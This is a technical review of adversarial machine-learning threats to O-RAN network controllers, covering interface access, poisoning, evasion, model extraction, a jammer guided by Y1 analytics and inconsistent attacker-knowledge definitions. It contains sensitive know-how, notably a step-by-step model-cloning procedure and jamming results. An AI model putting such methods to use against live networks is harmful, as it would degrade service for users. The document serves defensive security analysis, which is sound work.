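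This interface permits more families of attack than any other on the near-real-time controller. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues, 2024) describes several, using traffic steering as its example. A malicious xApp with read access could search for leftover training data to find out whether a certain person's records were in the training set. It could also collect the model's inputs and outputs to build a copy of the model. With write access, it could alter a user's data and watch how the predictions change, or corrupt data that the operator will use for training. WG11 now requires authentication and access control, whose history is discussed below.

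Consumers of Y1 analytics may be inside or outside the operator's trusted domain. They can request analytics once or subscribe to regular updates. The specification lists metrics such as throughput, delay and packet loss, which can cover single devices, slices or whole cells. A consumer only receives data, so it can't directly cause evasion or poisoning, but it can collect data for a surrogate model or learn when the network is busy. Y1 requires mutual TLS and OAuth, but Ganiyu and colleagues point out that the specification doesn't define detailed monitoring of consumers after they log in.

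### A1, R1 and O1

A1 links the two controllers. An attacker who can read it learns the operator's goals for the network from the policies and might obtain a model. An attacker who can write to it could send xApps a false forecast (evasion), replace a model (poisoning) or issue a harmful policy, which does not require attacking a model. A1 requires mutual TLS and OAuth.

An rApp can use R1 to obtain telemetry from many cells, take part in training models and request policies. Read access could help an attacker extract models and infer information about users. Write access could help an attacker poison models, because training happens on this side of the architecture in most deployment scenarios. R1 has the same interface requirements as A1. *ABElity* (Sowjanya, Saini and colleagues, 2025) notes that current implementations of both interfaces rely mainly on TLS to secure communication.

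Sources disagree about how well R1 restricts an rApp that has logged in. Riggio argues that the specifications leave partly open how narrow an rApp's permissions should be and what the platform must log. Gajjar and colleagues cite numbered requirements that the controller must restrict rApps according to their roles and attributes. Both could be right, because an operator could assign every rApp a role and still define a role that covers the whole network.

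O1 links the management layer to the network below it. rApps don't use O1 directly, but much of the data they receive over R1 comes from it. A base station that reports false performance data over O1 could therefore mislead an rApp's current model and poison the next version. An attacker at the management end could reconfigure the network directly. O1 uses mutual TLS and rules that specify which users may read or change each part of the configuration.

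| Interface | What an attacker could read | What an attacker could write | Attacks this permits | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air interface | Network configuration | A device's own reports; signal quality, by jamming | Evasion, later poisoning | Encryption specified by 3GPP |
| Open fronthaul | Control and timing messages, signal samples | The same | Evasion of models that analyse samples | TLS or SSH for management; MACsec optional elsewhere |
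| E2 | Telemetry, including data on single devices | False reports, control instructions | Evasion, later poisoning | IPsec, input validation |
| Shared data layer | Telemetry, device identities, outputs of xApps | The same | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, membership inference | Authentication, access by role or attribute |
| Y1 | Analytics | Nothing | Preparation of a surrogate model, targeted jamming | Mutual TLS, OAuth |
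| A1 | Policies, forecasts, models | The same | Evasion, poisoning, extraction | Mutual TLS, OAuth |
| R1 | Telemetry from many cells, training data | Forecasts, training data, policies | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, inferences about users | Mutual TLS, OAuth, access by role or attribute |
| O1 | Performance data, faults, configuration | The same | Evasion of rApps, poisoning | Mutual TLS, configuration access rules |

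The table shows what someone with full access to an interface could do. A real attacker would usually have less access, and this matters most for the shared data layer.

### Can one xApp change what another reads?

Many attacks on xApps depend on the assumption that a malicious xApp can write to data that the target xApp reads. In Dayaratne and colleagues' traffic steering system, one xApp collects measurements from the base stations and stores them in the shared data layer. A second xApp reads the measurements and predicts what throughput each device would get in each cell. A third uses the predictions to decide which devices to move. An xApp outside this system has no obvious need to write to any of this data, but if a malicious one can, it can control the predictions without changing the model.

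Dayaratne and colleagues assume that the malicious xApp can read and write to the shared data layer, and can subscribe and send instructions over E2. They justify this by citing other recent papers and a WG11 study of the near-real-time controller. They report that the study mentions a lack of authentication or authorisation for the databases.

*ZT-RIC* (2024) cites WG11 for a narrower claim, that the controller's database may leak raw data to a malicious xApp. This supports assuming that an attacker can read the database, but not that they can change its contents. Together, the two papers make unauthorised reading seem more plausible than unauthorised writing, although a database that really had no authentication would probably allow both.

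Even in 2024 the assumption did not match what operators wanted. Deutsche Telekom reported in 2023 that operators required certificates and OAuth for the near-real-time controller's programming interfaces. In its review of that year's work, the O-RAN ALLIANCE listed authentication, authorisation and "least privilege access control" among the controls in its requirements. Neither document shows that any controller protected its database in practice.

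*Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) makes the same assumption, arguing that the shared data layer is still not fully standardised and that malicious or compromised xApps could therefore manipulate its data. By the end of 2025, however, Gajjar and colleagues were citing a WG11 requirement that the controller authenticate an xApp before the xApp can use the shared data layer. They also describe role-based access control, which gives an xApp the permissions that go with its role, and attribute-based access control, which also considers properties such as the xApp's function or the current circumstances.

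A controller that follows these rules would not let an arbitrary xApp overwrite another's input. Gajjar and colleagues still consider the attack realistic, because an operator might give an xApp write access to telemetry that it only needs to read. The attack now depends on misconfigured access control rather than missing access control. Operators do make such mistakes, but an attack that needs one is less serious than an attack that works on every controller.

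A better argument for keeping the assumption is that some xApps have to write data that others read, even when nobody has made a mistake. The monitoring xApp in the traffic steering example needs write access to the measurements, so an attacker who compromises it gets that access under even the strictest rules. An attacker who compromises the prediction xApp can likewise falsify its predictions. Access control reduces the number of xApps worth compromising, perhaps from all of them to one or two, but it can't reduce it to zero.

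A paper that assumes write access should therefore state which xApp the attacker controls and which data that xApp may change. An attack through the monitoring xApp is compatible with the current requirements, but an attack through a newly installed power-saving xApp, for example, requires a misconfiguration or a controller that doesn't enforce them.

*KPI Poisoning* and *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* study false measurements sent over E2. Both assume that the controller is trustworthy and that the attacker falsifies the measurements before they reach it. Dayaratne and colleagues make the opposite assumption about the controller. An operator can't cover both cases by inspecting incoming E2 messages, because a malicious xApp can overwrite an honest report in the database after it passes inspection.

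### What audits of open-source controllers found

Audits suggest that open-source controllers have often lagged behind the requirements. Dayaratne and colleagues report that Hung and colleagues found unencrypted traffic in the component that manages connections to base stations. A malicious xApp on the controller could therefore read or alter messages that IPsec protects only outside the controller. Dayaratne and colleagues also cite a finding that xApps accept new routing tables, which determine where messages go, without checking who sent the tables, so an attacker could divert one xApp's data to another.

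*Open RAN*, by the security company Trend Micro, reports similar problems. The company's researchers disrupted or shut down the controller's E2 services in three ways, one of which might also have let an xApp intercept data it had no permission to see. They combined six attacks in a single xApp. They warn that badly written xApps could cause some of the same harm by accident. The effect on users may be limited, since base stations can run without E2.

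Other researchers have found many insecure components and settings in the container platform beneath the open-source controller. Together with the built-in passwords and poor input checks mentioned earlier, these flaws make unauthorised reading and writing look quite feasible in the audited software. The findings are weaker evidence about commercial networks. Trend Micro's *The Current State of Open RAN Security* expects many vendors to include the open-source code in their products, but vendors could fix the flaws before release. Each audit also covers only one version of software that keeps changing. For example, the O-RAN Software Community's *Security Architecture Prototyping* documents a prototype that protects rApps' connections with mutual TLS and OAuth.

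### A Y1 consumer that guides a jammer

Ganiyu and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with legitimate access to analytics. In their threat model, the attacker controls a Y1 consumer with valid credentials. The consumer receives only the analytics that the operator allows and does not try to break into the controller or the base station. It passes the analytics to a jammer, which uses them to transmit when interference is likely to do the most damage.

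The researchers built a small network with a base station, one user device, a near-real-time controller and a jammer, all on ordinary computers, with software radios for the over-the-air parts. An xApp collected measurements over E2 and stored them in the shared data layer. A Y1 service read the measurements and sent the consumer an update every second over mutual TLS. The researchers wrote this service themselves because open-source controllers did not support Y1.

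In the first experiment, the device received data at 4 megabits per second for about 75% of a roughly 270-second session, and nothing for the rest. The guided jammer transmitted whenever the reported bitrate passed a threshold. It was active 73% of the time and reduced throughput by 40.5%. A constant jammer reduced it by 45.4%, and one that switched on at random, 56% of the time, reduced it by 23.4%. If the random jammer's effect grew in proportion to its transmission time, it would reach about 30% when active as long as the guided one, so the analytics helped.

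But the guided jammer reduced its transmission time by roughly as much as the device spent idle. A busy cell with many users is rarely silent, so a jammer following this simple rule would have to transmit almost constantly there.

The second experiment addressed this by varying the traffic and limiting the jammer to between 10% and 25% of the session. The researchers first used a clustering algorithm, which groups similar measurements without labels, to learn what different traffic levels looked like. The jammer then ran only when traffic was heaviest.

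| Share of time available for jamming | Fall in throughput, random jammer | Fall in throughput, jammer aimed at heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1% | 11.5% |
| 15% | 10.0% | 14.6% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 16.7% |
| 25% | 11.9% | 18.1% |

The guided jammer clearly did better with larger budgets, but it had almost no advantage at 10%. The random jammer did worse at 20% than at 10%, although it had more time to transmit. This suggests that chance had a considerable effect in sessions of only 220 seconds, and the researchers give no margins of error. They also generated traffic at 4 megabits, 2 megabits and 500 kilobits per second, but labelled the clusters as 4 megabits, 500 kilobits and 100 kilobits.

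The numbers also call for caution because the base station used 4G software and several of the measurements are not in the current Y1 specification, although the researchers argue that the specified ones would serve the same purpose. More importantly, they did not compare the guided jammer with one that listens to the radio channel, which could detect heavy traffic by itself, perhaps faster than Y1's one-second updates. The study therefore shows that Y1 analytics are useful to a jammer, but not that they let it do anything it couldn't do with a receiver.

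The threat model is more convincing than the measurements. The attacker is a consumer that passes every check Y1 requires, so mutual TLS protects the analytics in transit but still delivers them to the attacker. The attack needs no write access, which makes it easier to prepare than most of the attacks on xApps described above.

### An rApp that listens through the message broker

The non-real-time controller has a comparable weakness. It can distribute performance data through a message broker, a program that receives data from producers and passes it to subscribed applications. Producers don't need to know who will use their data, but the broker's permissions determine which applications can read which data.

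According to Riggio, *Malicious rApps for Eavesdropping and Data Exfiltration in O-RAN Non-RT RIC* (Wu, Hung and colleagues, November 2025) showed that a malicious rApp can exploit this mechanism to eavesdrop on streams of performance data without detection. His summary is evidence that the weakness exists, but its extent is unclear because he does not report how much data the rApp obtained or how the researchers tested for detection. Encrypting the connections to the broker would not help if the broker itself delivers the data to the wrong rApp.

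Riggio's experiment gives some idea of what such data might reveal. He compared three levels of access and measured how long an rApp needed to reconstruct a mobility pattern from the data it received. The pattern was the rate of successful handovers in each cell for each hour of the day. He counted the reconstruction as successful when its similarity to the true pattern exceeded 0.85, on a scale where 1 means the two have the same shape.

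With broad access, the rApp needed 4.7 hours on average over ten runs (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 5.5). With moderate access, it needed 14.3 hours (12.1 to 16.5). With minimal access, it did not succeed within 24 hours.

The last result is true by definition. Riggio treats the reconstruction as impossible at the minimal level because that level excludes the handover success rates that make up the pattern. The other two results are more informative, but the pattern describes cells, not people. It might show that many people leave a district at five o'clock, but not where a particular person went. A measure based on handover rates therefore can't support Riggio's conclusion that an attacker could reconstruct the mobility profiles of user devices within one working shift. The experiment does show that broader access lets an rApp learn about movement in the network about three times as fast.

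### Does openness raise the risk?

A network can be "open" because its specifications are public, because it has more endpoints to connect to, or because other companies' code runs on its controllers. An operator can have one of these without the others. Each affects risk differently, so whether an open network is easier to attack than a closed one, as critics often argue, depends on how it is open.

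Public specifications save an attacker some work, and Riggio lists documented interfaces among the properties that make attacks easier. Ganiyu and colleagues were able to build a Y1 service from the specification even though the open-source controllers lacked one, and an attacker could do the same. But defenders can read the specifications too, and keeping them secret would not have fixed the flaws that the audits found. Unencrypted traffic inside a controller is a fault in the code and would be just as easy to exploit in a closed product once someone had found it.

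Additional endpoints are a more convincing cause of risk than published interface formats. An operator with no Y1 interface can't send analytics to a malicious Y1 consumer. A manufacturer could create the same risk by adding a secret interface that gave outsiders the same data.

Third-party code matters most for attacks on models. The malicious xApp in Dayaratne and colleagues' work and the rApp that listens through the broker both start on the controller with credentials from the operator. An operator that used only its own applications would greatly reduce this risk, even with every interface open and every specification public, but it would lose much of the benefit of O-RAN.

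The O-RAN ALLIANCE's threat catalogue supports this distinction. It states that the attack surface "expands considerably" compared with a conventional 3GPP network and lists causes including new interfaces and components, virtualisation, open-source code and support for machine learning. It does not list published specifications as a cause.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE nevertheless maintains that openness and security are compatible, claiming in its 2023 review that its specifications let operators run a network that exceeds the industry's expectations for an "open, interoperable, and secure" system. It publishes security requirements for each interface and component, together with tests that let operators check whether a product meets them without relying on the supplier's word. This is a good reason to prefer published security rules to secret ones, but it only helps if operators run the tests and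 suppliers fix the problems found.

Liang and Zhang make a stronger case that openness improves security. An operator can isolate a faulty component before the problem spreads. It can also install another company's security software as an xApp, which would be difficult on a closed base station, instead of waiting for one manufacturer to update its protection.

One weakness in the argument about security xApps is that many detection methods get their data from the shared data layer, as *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* notes. A malicious xApp that can alter this data could hide from the detector while misleading other models. The detector also needs broad read access, which would make it a valuable target for data theft. None of these works compares breaches in open and closed networks, so it is unclear whether the better monitoring outweighs the additional endpoints and third-party code.

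## White-box, grey-box and black-box attackers

An attacker who can reach a model's data still has to know what to change. Researchers usually classify attackers by how much they know about the model. Roughly, a white-box attacker knows the model completely, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker knows nothing about its internals. Sources define these terms differently, and several don't separate what an attacker knows from what the attacker can access.

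An attacker can know a model in detail without being able to alter its inputs, or the reverse. If an operator downloads a power-saving model from a public repository and uses it unchanged, anyone can study a copy, but few people can alter the load figures that the model reads in the live network. An attacker who controls a malicious rApp might have permission to alter those figures but know nothing about the model except its purpose.

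### Levels of knowledge

Habler and colleagues list knowledge separately from access, with three levels for the model and four for its data:

| Subject | Level | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hyperparameters | The exact algorithm and the settings chosen before training, such as the layout of a neural network |
| Model | Algorithm | The algorithm, but not its settings |
| Model | Task | What kind of input the model takes and what kind of output it gives |
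| Data | Training data | Some or all of the training records, and how the pipeline transforms them |
| Data | Features | Which raw data the pipeline uses and how it turns them into features |
| Data | Raw data | Which raw data the pipeline uses, but not the transformations |
| Data | Statistical properties | How the values in the training data are distributed |

An attacker with task knowledge of the power-saving rApp knows that it reads load figures and switches cells on or off. An attacker with feature knowledge might also know that it uses each cell's load over the past 12 time steps, as in the version Gajjar and colleagues tested.

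None of the three model levels includes the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Someone who knew every hyperparameter could train a similar model but would probably end up with different weights. Habler and colleagues add a category for knowledge of the exact model in their table of attacks, and this category presumably covers the weights.

They then sort attacks under three labels, none of which is grey-box. White-box attacks require access to the model's internal parameters, interactive black-box attacks require only the ability to query the model, and complete black-box attacks require no access to it. These definitions are based on access and don't use the seven levels of knowledge.

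The labels also conflict with the rest of the analysis. Habler and colleagues label evasion through a surrogate, a copy that the attacker trains to imitate the target, as complete black-box, but they list decision-based queries among its requirements. They may mean only that the attacker has to send the finished input to the target, which they count as a query elsewhere. But every evasion attack involves that step, so by their own definition none could be complete black-box.

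A second conflict concerns an attacker who knows the hyperparameters and the training data but not the weights. Their table of attacks lists this combination under both white-box evasion and complete black-box evasion. They explain the white-box version as one in which the attacker trains a surrogate and never sees the target's parameters. Nearly the same attack by the same attacker could therefore be labelled either white-box or complete black-box, the two labels that are furthest apart.

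### Where the definitions disagree

Version 5 of the threat catalogue from the O-RAN ALLIANCE's WG11 applies the three labels to data poisoning. (The catalogue had reached version 8 by February 2026.)

- **Black-box:** The attacker controls a data source and inserts false data that the operator uses for training. They need to know the model's inputs and outputs, but no details of the algorithm or its parameters.
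- **Grey-box:** The attacker can query the training database, the data streams that feed online models, or the model itself. The answers may reveal details of the algorithm and its settings, so the attacker can choose the false data that would harm that algorithm most.
- **White-box:** The attacker fully knows the algorithm and its settings, including thresholds and hyperparameters. They can poison the model slowly, which makes the attack very hard to detect.

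The grey-box entry defines an attacker by access and then explains what knowledge that access might bring. This is a sensible way to describe how attackers learn, but it makes the label depend on the access they start with. The catalogue's entries on model inversion, its term for data reconstruction, instead classify someone who submits inputs, studies the predictions and refines the inputs as a black-box attacker. The ability to query a model therefore makes an attacker grey-box in one part of the catalogue and black-box in another.

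For membership inference, the catalogue mentions all three labels but does not specify how much knowledge each implies. Its entry on altering a deployed model's input, which covers evasion, gives no level of knowledge. This omission is significant because most published attacks on xApps are evasion attacks, and their results depend heavily on what the attacker knows.

*The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen et al., 2026) defines the labels almost entirely by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and its hyperparameters, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model or its parameters. The black-box attacker is defined by access instead, and can access only the model and its output. The paper credits the classification to a 2024 WG11 study, so WG11's own documents may be inconsistent.

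Applying the definitions to four attackers gives the following results:

| Attacker | Habler and colleagues | O-RAN ALLIANCE, poisoning | O-RAN ALLIANCE, inversion | Losada and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the task, never sees an answer | Complete black-box | Black-box | No label | No clear label |
| Submits inputs and sees answers, knows little else | Interactive black-box | Grey-box | Black-box | Black-box |
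| Knows the algorithm and hyperparameters, not the weights | White-box or complete black-box | White-box | No label | Grey-box or white-box |
| Knows the weights as well | White-box | White-box | White-box | White-box |

The sources agree only on the last row. An operator who asks a supplier to test a model against "grey-box attackers" could therefore get a test with query access and no inside knowledge, or one with inside knowledge and no queries.

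Some surveys don't classify attacks by what the attacker knows about the model. *Rogue Cell* (2025), which presents an attack by an untrusted cell, compares published attacks on O-RAN by actor, type of attack and mitigation. One entry is an evasion attack in which a malicious xApp uses methods that need the model's gradients, which show how to change each input value to increase the model's error. An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradients exactly, but can approximate them with a surrogate model. The comparison would describe both attackers in the same way, although only the first needs the operator's model.

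### A phone and an xApp under the same label

Two published attacks show how broad the term "black-box" is. In the first, by Habler and colleagues, the attacker manipulates a phone's signal so that the traffic steering application rates good service as poor. The network then wastes resources analysing the phone and moving it between cells. The attacker knows which cell is serving the phone and what the application is for.

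In the second, Gajjar and colleagues assume a malicious xApp that reads another xApp's inputs and predictions and can overwrite the inputs. They call this attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know the target model's architecture. By the same reasoning, the phone is also a black-box attacker.

| | Phone | xApp |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Task | Task |
| What it can read | Its own serving cell | The model's inputs and predictions |
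| What it can write | Its own signal and reports | The inputs that the model reads |
| What it learns from one decision | Whether it has moved to another cell | The exact answer to a known input |

The phone also controls only part of the model's input and can't be sure why a handover happened. The experiment did not reproduce these difficulties. The open-source software lacked the xApp for predicting service quality and offered only a fixed dataset, so Habler and colleagues attacked a classifier that rates signals as excellent, good, average or poor. They used HopSkipJump, which needs only the classifier's decisions, although they describe query-based evasion in general as requiring confidence scores. The attack started with one poor and one excellent signal from the training set and searched between them for an input that the classifier would get wrong.

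The attacker in the experiment had more knowledge and access than the phone in the threat model. They held two training records, which counts as training data knowledge on Habler and colleagues' scale, and they saw the classifier's rating at each step, whereas the phone would see only a change of cell. A real phone might record its own good and bad signals to replace the training records, but it would not see the ratings. The experiment therefore shows that someone who can query this classifier can fool it, but not that a phone can do so through the network.

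A usable threat model would avoid this confusion by stating separately what the attacker knows at the start, what they could learn later, and what access they have. Separating knowledge from access also helps an operator choose protections. The O-RAN ALLIANCE now lists model confidentiality among its mandatory requirements for machine learning. Keeping the model file secret makes it harder for an attacker to gain white-box knowledge, but it doesn't stop an xApp from reading predictions and overwriting inputs. Restricting what the xApp may write would do more to prevent that attack.

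An operator can revoke an xApp's access permissions immediately, but the attacker keeps any knowledge already gained. A saved copy of the model remains useful to another attacker with write access at least until the operator retrains the original, and possibly afterwards if the new model makes similar errors.

### How access becomes knowledge

An attacker with enough access can acquire much of the knowledge they lack through model extraction (also called model stealing or cloning), in which they train a surrogate on the target model's outputs. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) distinguishes extraction from direct theft, in which the attacker copies the model file and obtains the actual weights. Extraction produces a model that behaves similarly but may have a completely different structure.

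An imperfect surrogate can still help an attacker, because an input that fools one model often fools another that does the same task. Researchers call this transferability. The attacker has full knowledge of their own surrogate, so they can run a white-box attack on it and use the resulting input change against the target. They can also prepare the attack offline. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the original system's access controls and usage limits no longer apply there.

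The O-RAN ALLIANCE's catalogue covers this route in several entries. One concerns attackers who submit queries and receive labels or confidence scores. The entries on model stealing cover lost intellectual property, leaked private data, and the use of a stolen model to prepare evasion attacks. An operator who treated model stealing mainly as a commercial risk would overlook the last of these, which is the most relevant to the network's service.

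Gajjar and colleagues clone a model in five steps:

1. They record the data that the target application reads and the decision it makes each time. They use only the decision, without confidence scores.
2. They divide the records into a training set and a validation set, with the same proportion of each decision in both.
3. They train several types of model on the training set. If a model stops improving on the validation set, they first reduce the size of its learning steps and then end its training.
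4. They compare the models on the validation set and choose the one that agrees with the target most often. They call this rate of agreement the cloning accuracy.
5. They keep this model as the surrogate.

The procedure is passive, whereas many extraction attacks choose their queries, and some adapt each query to what the surrogate has not yet learned. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* also describes attacks that start without any suitable data and generate synthetic inputs. On a RAN controller, submitting a synthetic input could mean overwriting live telemetry, which might cause visible errors before the surrogate was ready. An xApp that only observes avoids this risk, but it can collect data only from situations that happen to occur on the network.

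Gajjar and colleagues tested the procedure on a power-saving rApp and two versions of an interference classification xApp. One version analyses spectrograms, which are images that show a signal's strength by time and frequency. The other uses measurements such as signal quality and throughput. The researchers compared five surrogates for the spectrogram version and the rApp. In the table, "Same design" is a surrogate with the target's architecture. DenseNet, ResNet and MobileNet are well-known image recognition networks, and the last surrogate has a single layer.

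| Surrogate | Cloning accuracy, interference classification (spectrograms) | Cloning accuracy, power saving |
|---|---|---|
| Same design | 0.989 | 0.9979 |
| DenseNet | 0.996 | 0.9939 |
| ResNet | 0.988 | 0.9975 |
| MobileNet | 0.828 | 0.9959 |
| One layer | 0.623 | 0.8450 |

For the version of the xApp that uses measurements, the surrogate reached 0.977. An attacker who knows nothing about the architecture can therefore copy all three models very closely. Knowing the architecture gave almost no advantage in copying, and DenseNet agreed with the spectrogram classifier slightly more often than the surrogate with the classifier's own architecture did.

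Among the weakest scores, the 0.623 for the spectrogram classifier is not much better than guessing. The classifier has two possible answers, and the data contained equal numbers of both, so guessing would agree with it about half the time. The power-saving model has six possible answers, but the score of 0.8450 may be less impressive than it looks if one answer is much more common than the others.

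### How long an attacker would have to watch

Cloning needs few observations. Gajjar and colleagues used 3,000 spectrograms to clone one version of the xApp and 1,455 sets of measurements to clone the other. They took the measurements every half second to one second, so an attacker could collect 1,455 sets in 12 to 24 minutes.

Collecting the data on a live network would probably take longer, because the researchers created interference for half of their data. If interference were present 1% of the time, collecting 700 examples of it would take roughly 10 to 20 hours. The spectrogram results may also somewhat overstate the attack's success. The cloning set was as large as the entire spectrogram collection, so it probably included some of the target's training examples, which a real attacker might not have.

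Power-saving decisions come much less often. The study used load data at 15-minute intervals. If the rApp makes one decision per interval, an attacker who sees a single site gets 96 examples a day and would need about a month to collect 3,000. An attacker who sees a whole city could collect them within hours. Excessive read permissions therefore speed up cloning as well as expose data, even if the attacker can't yet change anything.

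### What the missing knowledge costs

Researchers compare attackers by their perturbation budget (ε), the largest change an attacker allows themselves to make to an input. An attacker who knows more about the model should need a smaller budget. Gajjar and colleagues compared their attack on the spectrogram classifier with an earlier white-box attack on the same xApp and found that the budgets differed by only 0.09.

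They don't relate this gap to the total budget, but their other results allow a rough estimate. They treat an attack as successful when the classifier's accuracy falls to 0.5, no better than guessing. With DenseNet as the surrogate, a universal perturbation (one change computed in advance and added to every input) would reach that point at an ε of about 0.43, if accuracy falls steadily between the budgets they tested. If they measured the gap there, the white-box attacker would need an ε of about 0.34, so the black-box attacker would need a budget about a quarter larger.

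But the disadvantage depends on the kind of attack. The next table gives the classifier's accuracy under attack, so lower numbers are better for the attacker. A simple method computes the tailored changes separately for each input.

| Surrogate | Cloning accuracy | Universal, ε = 0.3 | Universal, ε = 0.5 | Tailored, ε = 0.1 | Tailored, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design | 0.989 | 0.603 | 0.358 | 0.220 | 0.017 |
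| DenseNet | 0.996 | 0.745 | 0.373 | 0.872 | 0.221 |
| ResNet | 0.988 | 0.895 | 0.764 | 0.707 | 0.258 |
| MobileNet | 0.828 | 0.847 | 0.598 | 0.899 | 0.382 |
| One layer | 0.623 | 0.898 | 0.720 | 0.972 | 0.472 |

With universal perturbations at ε = 0.5, a DenseNet surrogate works almost as well for the attacker as one that shares the target's architecture. With tailored perturbations at ε = 0.1, an attacker who knows the architecture reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.220, while one who uses DenseNet leaves it at 0.872. Keeping the architecture secret would therefore protect an operator against small tailored perturbations, but hardly at all against a large universal one.

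The label is doubtful here too. Gajjar and colleagues call a surrogate with the same design as the target the best case for a black-box attack, but an attacker who knows the target's architecture has partial knowledge and would be grey-box by Losada and colleagues' definition. In the power-saving experiment, Gajjar and colleagues call the corresponding attack white-box, but they report a cloning accuracy for that surrogate, which suggests that it was a trained copy and not the original model.

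### A faithful copy can make a weak attack

The results only partly support the assumption, used in step 4 of the cloning procedure, that the most accurate copy produces the strongest attack. The one-layer surrogate was the least accurate copy of the interference classifier, at 0.623, while ResNet reached 0.988. Yet with universal perturbations at ε = 0.5, the one-layer surrogate reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.720, compared with 0.764 for ResNet, and changed the inputs less on average.

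The evidence for this reversal is weak. The two surrogates perform almost equally at ε = 0.3, ResNet does much better with tailored changes, and neither lowers the classifier's accuracy to 0.5 with a universal perturbation. Gajjar and colleagues report no repeated runs, so a difference of 0.044 could be due to chance. MobileNet provides better evidence. It agreed with the target much less often than ResNet, but its universal perturbation at ε = 0.5 reduced accuracy to 0.598, which is 0.166 lower than ResNet's did.

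A likely explanation is that cloning accuracy measures agreement on ordinary inputs, whereas an attack depends on how the models respond to altered ones. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* notes that a surrogate can have useful accuracy without reproducing the target's exact decision boundary, the line between inputs that the model classifies differently. Two models could agree on 99% of normal spectrograms and still have different boundaries, so a change that crosses the surrogate's boundary might not cross the target's.

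The power-saving results support the same conclusion. Among surrogates whose design differs from the target's, the selection rule would pick ResNet, but MobileNet was more successful at forcing a chosen decision at ε = 0.5. Their cloning accuracies differed by only 0.0016, which gave little basis for choosing between them.

A real attacker would have trouble exploiting this, because they couldn't easily compare the surrogates' attacks without trying them on the live model. A defender can compare them in a laboratory. An operator who tests a model with only the most accurate surrogate could underestimate the risk, so they should test it with several, including some that copy it badly.

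## Impact on the network and the rating of risk

An attacker can fool a model without harming anybody, so a threat model should separate three levels of impact:

| Level | What goes wrong | Possible measures | Example for the power-saving rApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model gives a wrong output | Accuracy, share of attacks that succeed | It forecasts a low load for a busy cell |
| Control | The network takes a wrong action | Number and duration of wrong actions | The network switches the cell off |
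| Service | Users or the operator suffer | Lost throughput, dropped connections, higher costs | Users in the area get slow connections |

An error at one level doesn't always reach the next. Habler and colleagues describe traffic steering in which the operator's A1 policy can set a threshold for moving a device to another cell. If a false prediction doesn't cross the threshold, the device stays where it is. If it does, the handover uses network resources, but the user may still not notice.

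Attacks on confidentiality bypass the first two levels. An attacker who recovers training records can harm the people described in them while the model and the network continue to work normally.

### The same error at night and at peak load

The following example uses invented numbers. Four neighbouring cells can each carry 100 megabits per second and reach every user in the area. The operator allows a cell to sleep only if its load falls below 10 megabits per second. An attacker makes the power-saving rApp switch off two of the cells for 15 minutes when all four should stay on.

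| | Night | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Load on each cell before the attack | 15 Mbit/s | 90 Mbit/s |
| Total demand | 60 Mbit/s | 360 Mbit/s |
| Capacity of the two remaining cells | 200 Mbit/s | 200 Mbit/s |
| Demand the network can't meet | 0 | 160 Mbit/s (44%) |
| Data not delivered in 15 minutes | 0 | 18 gigabytes |

The model makes the same error at night and at peak load, and the network takes the same wrong action. At night no user loses throughput and the operator saves some electricity, but at peak load the network fails to carry almost half of the traffic.

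Accuracy doesn't reveal this difference. If the rApp makes 96 decisions a day and gets only this one wrong, its accuracy is 99% in both cases. An attacker who caused 20 such errors at night would reduce accuracy to 79% without affecting users, so ranking the attacks by accuracy would rate the harmless attack as the more serious. A test of the rApp should therefore report the load at the time of each error, or measure throughput directly, as Ganiyu and colleagues did with their jammer.

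Throughput is also an imperfect measure of harm. If the remaining cells didn't cover the whole area, the night-time error could leave a few people unable to call an ambulance, even though almost no traffic would be lost.

### Goals, threats and security properties

Security engineers often classify impact by the property an attack violates. Integrity means that data and systems are correct and unaltered, availability means that they work when needed, and confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the information. Habler and colleagues name three goals for attackers, which correspond to these properties: tampering, denial of service and information disclosure. Their seven threat categories fit the properties as follows:

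| Threat category | Attacker's goal | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Tampering | Integrity |
| Model corruption | Tampering, denial of service | Integrity, availability |
| Membership inference | Information disclosure | Confidentiality |
| Data property inference | Information disclosure | Confidentiality |
| Data reconstruction | Information disclosure | Confidentiality |
| Model extraction | Information disclosure | Confidentiality |
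| Resource exhaustion | Denial of service | Availability |

Model corruption is roughly the result of poisoning. In data property inference, the attacker learns something general about the training data, such as the average service quality in a cell, without identifying any record. Habler and colleagues call the third property "privacy", but "confidentiality" fits better, because a competitor who copies a model harms its owner but may learn nothing about users.

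An attack can violate one property of the model and another property of the network. Habler and colleagues illustrate denial of service with a model that wrongly rates one cell as the best for every device, so that all users end up in it. Users lose availability because the model's output has lost its integrity. The power-saving attack at peak load also affects both properties, although the table lists evasion only under integrity. An operator who wants to know who would suffer should record the effect on the service separately from the effect on the model.

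### The catalogue of threats to machine learning

Version 5 of the O-RAN ALLIANCE's threat catalogue contains 37 entries on machine learning in 12 groups. Each entry has an identifier, a title, a description, a type of threat (such as tampering), a type of impact and a list of affected assets. Eleven also list vulnerabilities. The entries have no field for the attacker or the access they need, although some descriptions mention one or the other. An operator therefore has to add this information to turn an entry into a threat model.

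| Group | Entries | What the attacker does | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input manipulation | 4 | Alters training data, labels or live input, or queries the model | Medium |
| Data poisoning | 3 | Inserts false training data | High |
| Membership inference | 3 | Finds out whose data the model learned from | High |
| Model stealing | 3 | Copies the model for profit, for private data or to prepare an attack | Medium |
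| Model inversion | 2 | Reconstructs training data | 1 High, 1 Medium |
| Supply chain | 6 | Tampers with data, models, hardware, libraries or maintenance interfaces | 1 High, 5 Medium |
| Output integrity | 2 | Alters the model's output | High |
| Model poisoning | 4 | Changes the model's parameters or code | 3 High, 1 Medium |
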